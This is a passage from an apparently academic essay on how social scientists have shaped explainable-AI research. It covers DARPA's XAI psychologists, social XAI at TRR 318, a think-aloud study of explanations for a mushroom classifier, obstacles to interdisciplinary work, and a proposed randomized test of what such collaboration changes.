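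The program's design shows how an omission could last. Patients asked questions by clicking on highlighted phrases or choosing from menus, so they could ask only about topics the builders had included. The program also planned its text around goals, one of which was to make the patient believe that the diagnosis was migraine. To do this, it listed the typical symptoms, pointed out which ones the patient had reported, and added that migraine often runs in families. It took the doctor's diagnosis as given and had no step for pointing out symptoms that didn't fit, though a careful patient might notice typical symptoms that they had not reported.

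The two accounts of the project are compatible. The team could act on the fear of brain tumours by adding a passage and moving it to the top. Acting on the interviews about violence, or treating colleagues with migraine as authorities on the condition, would have meant overruling the doctors. This suggests that social scientists can more easily change what an explanation covers than who decides what it covers. The evidence that the decision-makers are harder to change is one participant's view of her own colleagues, as retold by an admirer.

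Some of what the team learned seems to have lasted. Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues (1998), in *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration*, still start from the need for doctors and patients to understand each other's requests and concerns. Its four authors all worked in computer science or AI, though, and Forsythe was not among them. Other builders had learned less. In *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System* (1995), Forsythe complains that people were still producing systems that could hold a dialogue with users without having investigated what those users wanted to know. Her complaint is a reason not to idealize the first wave of explanation research.

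### Psychologists in DARPA's programme

In its XAI programme, DARPA gave psychologists the separate task of telling the technical teams what makes a good explanation and how to test one. Three of the main members of this group were Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, whose research on expert decisions later influenced Miller's evaluative AI. They worked with William Clancey, a computer scientist from the expert-systems era.

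Their main product was a literature review, first released in February 2018. For the 2019 version, Mueller and colleagues added nearly 200 references and a section on testing with people. They ask XAI researchers to report experiments as psychologists do, with details of the participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions. They also note that many experiments implicitly rely on users to explain things to themselves. An applicant who sees a SHAP chart has to infer a reason from the bars, so a good test score may reflect the applicant's effort as much as the quality of the chart. Mueller and colleagues see promise in asking people to predict the system's decisions and then interviewing them about how they think it works.

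This advice came too late to shape the technical teams' original plans. DARPA had invited proposals in 2016, so the teams had chosen their approaches before the first version of the review appeared. The psychologists had more opportunity to influence the programme's user studies. But DARPA had wanted user studies from the start, so the large number of participants is stronger evidence of DARPA's priorities than of the psychologists' influence.

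Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) write that explanations can be especially helpful when the AI is wrong, can influence trust, and can give users a richer idea of how a system works. One of the sources they cite for this is the programme's retrospective, by Gunning and colleagues (2021). These findings are about explanations in general. To learn what the psychologists contributed, DARPA would have had to compare teams that had their advice with teams that did not.

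Outside the programme, the advice on reporting has not become standard practice. Suh and colleagues found user studies that did not give the number of participants, although some may be older than the advice.

Hoffman, Mueller and Klein continued the work in *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, for which they and two colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Interviewees wanted to know how a system fails as well as how it works, and wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. A loan officer, for example, has to explain decisions to applicants, and a chart that satisfies the officer may not help with that.

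Hoffman and colleagues turned the interviews into a "Playbook" for developers, which lists what people in different roles want from explanations. They call these wishes "desirements" because they describe problems but not solutions. An engineer who reads the Playbook therefore still has to do most of the work of turning them into designs. The interviews also complicate the common advice to design one explanation per type of user, because people in the same group often had different responsibilities and the same person often had several.

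### Explanation as joint work

The German research centre TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", starts from a theory of explanation and involves linguists and computer scientists at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. In 2021 Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues proposed that explanation is a social practice, which the explainer and the listener build together. For example, a loan officer can notice that an applicant looks puzzled and explain which debts count, while a SHAP chart does not change in response to the applicant's reaction.

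In 2023 Rohlfing and two computer scientists organised a four-day meeting in Japan on the idea. Their report, *Social Explainable AI* (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing, 2023), says that people explain things through several channels at once, such as speech, gesture and gaze, in small steps to which both sides contribute, and by following familiar patterns. The point about patterns comes from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who studied parents reading picture books to children. The parent calls for attention, asks what the picture shows, gives the name and responds to the child's attempt. Once the child knows the routine, the name is the only new thing to learn. At the meeting, Anna-Lisa Vollmer of Bielefeld made a version of Cooper's complaint about programmers. She said that robots that learn from people also rely on routines, but that developers fix these in advance to suit the learning algorithm.

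Främling and colleagues present their account as going beyond Miller's, which they describe as treating explanations as selective and contrastive. That description understates Miller's account, which includes an imaginary conversation about spiders in which the user can object and ask for more. Their account adds the listener's continuous feedback, much of it wordless, and the claim that this feedback shapes the explanation.

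Kary Främling argued at the meeting that building such a system also requires different mathematics. Suppose an applicant to the earlier lender has an income of 65,000 and debts of 20,000. Compared with the average applicant's figures, the income contributes 2 × (6.5 − 5) = +3 to the score and the debt contributes −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. A program designed to start with a simple explanation might combine the two into one item called "finances". Their contributions would cancel out, and the program would tell the applicant that finances made no difference. Främling's method avoids this by scoring separately how much a group of inputs could change the output and how favourable their current values are. The collaboration did not produce this method, which he brought to the meeting, but the example shows that a theory of conversation can give engineers a technical reason to prefer one method to another.

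The meeting produced an agreed idea of social XAI and the outline of a handbook. Rohlfing opened it by reviewing six recent surveys of XAI, and concluded that researchers recognised the social side of explanation but still mostly served developers' needs. Systems flexible enough to let both sides shape the explanation were lacking, five years after Miller's survey had called for them. As an organiser of a meeting on social XAI, Rohlfing was likely to conclude that the field needed more of it, but her conclusion fits other signs that researchers have adopted the vocabulary faster than the practice. The second chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built goes some way towards the flexibility she wanted.

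### Asking mushroom experts

Social scientists can also join at the end, to study how people interpret existing explanations. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) did this in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*. Three of the eight authors belong to an AI laboratory at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and five to its institute of information studies. The team trained a model that separated edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones with 99.97% accuracy. They explained the model with SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and simple if-then rules called anchors, then asked 39 people to think aloud while looking at slides of the results.

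| Group | What they did with the explanations | How they rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom experts | Checked the data against their own knowledge | Fairly understandable, moderately hard to interpret |
| Students used to data analysis | Tried to work out the charts | Fairly understandable, moderately or rather hard to interpret |
| Students of social sciences and humanities | Tried to work out the charts | Rather incomprehensible and hard to interpret |

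Some experts gave up on a slide and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they could not read the chart or because they thought the data useless for identifying a species. A multiple-choice test would have recorded both as wrong answers, so having the experts think aloud revealed a difference that a more usual user study would have missed. The experts still rated the explanations as fairly understandable, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

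Bobek and colleagues conclude that the experts bypassed the model and related the charts directly to real mushrooms. But the main question put to participants was what each chart showed about telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. That question is about mushrooms rather than the model, and every expert sensibly replied that it depends on the species. The experts might have paid more attention to the model if the interviewers had asked why it called a particular mushroom poisonous. The team's social-science methods were careful, but the question didn't clearly separate understanding a model from understanding what it predicts.

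The students liked the anchors, and none of them put these among the slides to discard. They asked for titles, legends and, before each chart, a short explanation of how it works. A programmer could make these changes in an afternoon. They would improve the presentation of existing methods but would not show whether those methods answer the questions people have.

### Obstacles to working together

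Social scientists often join a project after others have set its goals. *'We have opened a can of worms'* (2024) describes eight months of meetings between social scientists and two data scientists who were building a tool to detect misinformation. The collaboration began after the technical project had been funded, and ran independently of that project's deadlines. The tool did not produce explanations, but the difficulties would be much the same in XAI.

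The social scientists asked what counted as true for the tool. The data scientists had used fact-checkers' verdicts, and acknowledged that fact-checkers sometimes disagreed about the same claim. A platform that relied on the tool could suppress a true post because of a mistaken verdict. The data scientists were open about such problems but considered them outside the project, which had a short timetable and accuracy as its measure of success. One of them asked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" They published their first results on schedule without mentioning what the collaboration had found, but they released the code that built their dataset so that others could check the decisions behind it.

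Publishing the joint work was also a problem. Few outlets specialise in such research, and technical venues may lack reviewers who know social-science methods. The team presented its paper at FAccT, an interdisciplinary conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and published it in a social-science journal, where people who build misinformation detectors may never see it.

Different vocabularies also make collaboration harder. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of public-sector AI about explainability and contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision. Some had never come across the word "contestability", and one used "redress" instead. Another said that in their experience "the different disciplines are not talking to each other", and described collaboration as "painful".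 An expert with both legal and technical experience found it hard to find the right level of detail for a discussion.

People from different disciplines can also use the same word without noticing that they disagree about what it requires. The experts used "explainability" for two things, which Schmude and colleagues call descriptive and normative. A refused loan applicant who receives the lender's formula has a descriptive explanation. A normative explanation would give the reason the lender counts years in a job at all, and identify who is responsible for that choice. An engineer could think the formula was enough, while a lawyer still expected something the applicant could dispute. Several of the interviewees had sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission on trustworthy AI. One recalled that lawyers, human rights experts and practitioners all agreed that explainability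 was essential, and another recalled that the group knew it was not fully achievable. Agreeing on a principle is easier than agreeing on what a system must do to satisfy it. Schmude and colleagues found many of their interviewees through their own contacts, so the sample probably favours people who already cared about the subject.

Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making problems* that such friction can be useful. They come from fields including sociology, philosophy, anthropology and the quantitative study of science, and had mapped research on AI ethics together. When David Moats, a sociologist, said he could not produce a map that "worked", a colleague asked what he meant. Moats was used to studying arguments on social media, so he was looking for a controversy with clear camps, while the colleague wanted to find large-scale patterns. The team ended up using its maps to start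 discussions among people in the field, which nobody had planned.

Each member later listed the project's turning points, and the team traced every one to a moment of tension between disciplines. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because working backwards from turning points misses any tensions that led nowhere, and because the team was testing a philosopher's claim that disciplinary tensions produce new problems. Moats and colleagues also had unusual freedom, since for most of them the project was a part-time interest without deadlines. The data scientists with the misinformation tool did not have that freedom, and their first papers mostly left out the difficult questions they had raised. Tension between disciplines probably helps only when a team has time to change direction and members who feel safe asking awkward questions. By Ferguson's account, the colleagues with migraine did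 not feel able to ask them.

### Finding out what collaboration causes

These cases show what happened during collaborations, but not what the same computer scientists would have done alone. Comparing the mixed-field papers that Jacovi counted with the rest would not show this either, because mixed teams choose different problems, and some problems call for user studies whoever works on them.

Suppose that 80% of papers on explaining diagnoses to patients include a user study, compared with 10% of papers on explaining image classifiers to engineers, and that collaboration changes neither figure. If 70% of mixed teams' papers and 20% of other teams' papers are about diagnoses, and the rest are about classifiers, then 59% of mixed teams' papers will include a user study, compared with 24% of other teams' papers. The gap of 35 percentage points comes entirely from the choice of topic, but a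 reader could easily attribute it to working with a psychologist.

Comparing only papers on the same topic would remove this error but might introduce another. A psychologist may be the reason a team turned from engineers to patients. Moats and colleagues think collaboration mainly changes the problem a team works on, and a comparison within topics would miss that effect.

A lottery would avoid both errors. A funder could invite applications from technical teams willing to work with a social scientist, and divide the successful ones at random into three groups. Each team in the first group would get a social scientist before writing its detailed plan, and each team in the second would get one only when it was ready to test. Teams in the third would get the same money to spend as they liked. Comparing the first group with the third would separate the effect of the colleague from that of extra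 resources. Comparing the first with the second would show whether arriving early matters, as the migraine and misinformation projects suggest. Assessors who did not know a team's group would record what problem it chose and whether its design built on research about explanation, and would test how well users could predict the system's decisions.

The funder should also follow the computer scientists' later papers, especially those they write without the social scientist. If these papers still draw on research on explanation, the collaboration changed how the computer scientists think, as the argument about disciplinary makeup predicts. If they don't, the social scientist was supplying skills that the computer scientists didn't acquire themselves.

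Such an experiment would be expensive because each group would need about 42 teams to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of teams that build on this research. A university could run a cheaper version in a course, with student teams all explaining the same loan model, although students have fewer habits to unlearn than established researchers. Funders could also use their existing records to compare technical researchers whose joint applications with social scientists narrowly succeeded with those whose applications narrowly failed. Both sets of researchers wanted to collaborate, so a difference in their later work would be hard to attribute to prior interest.
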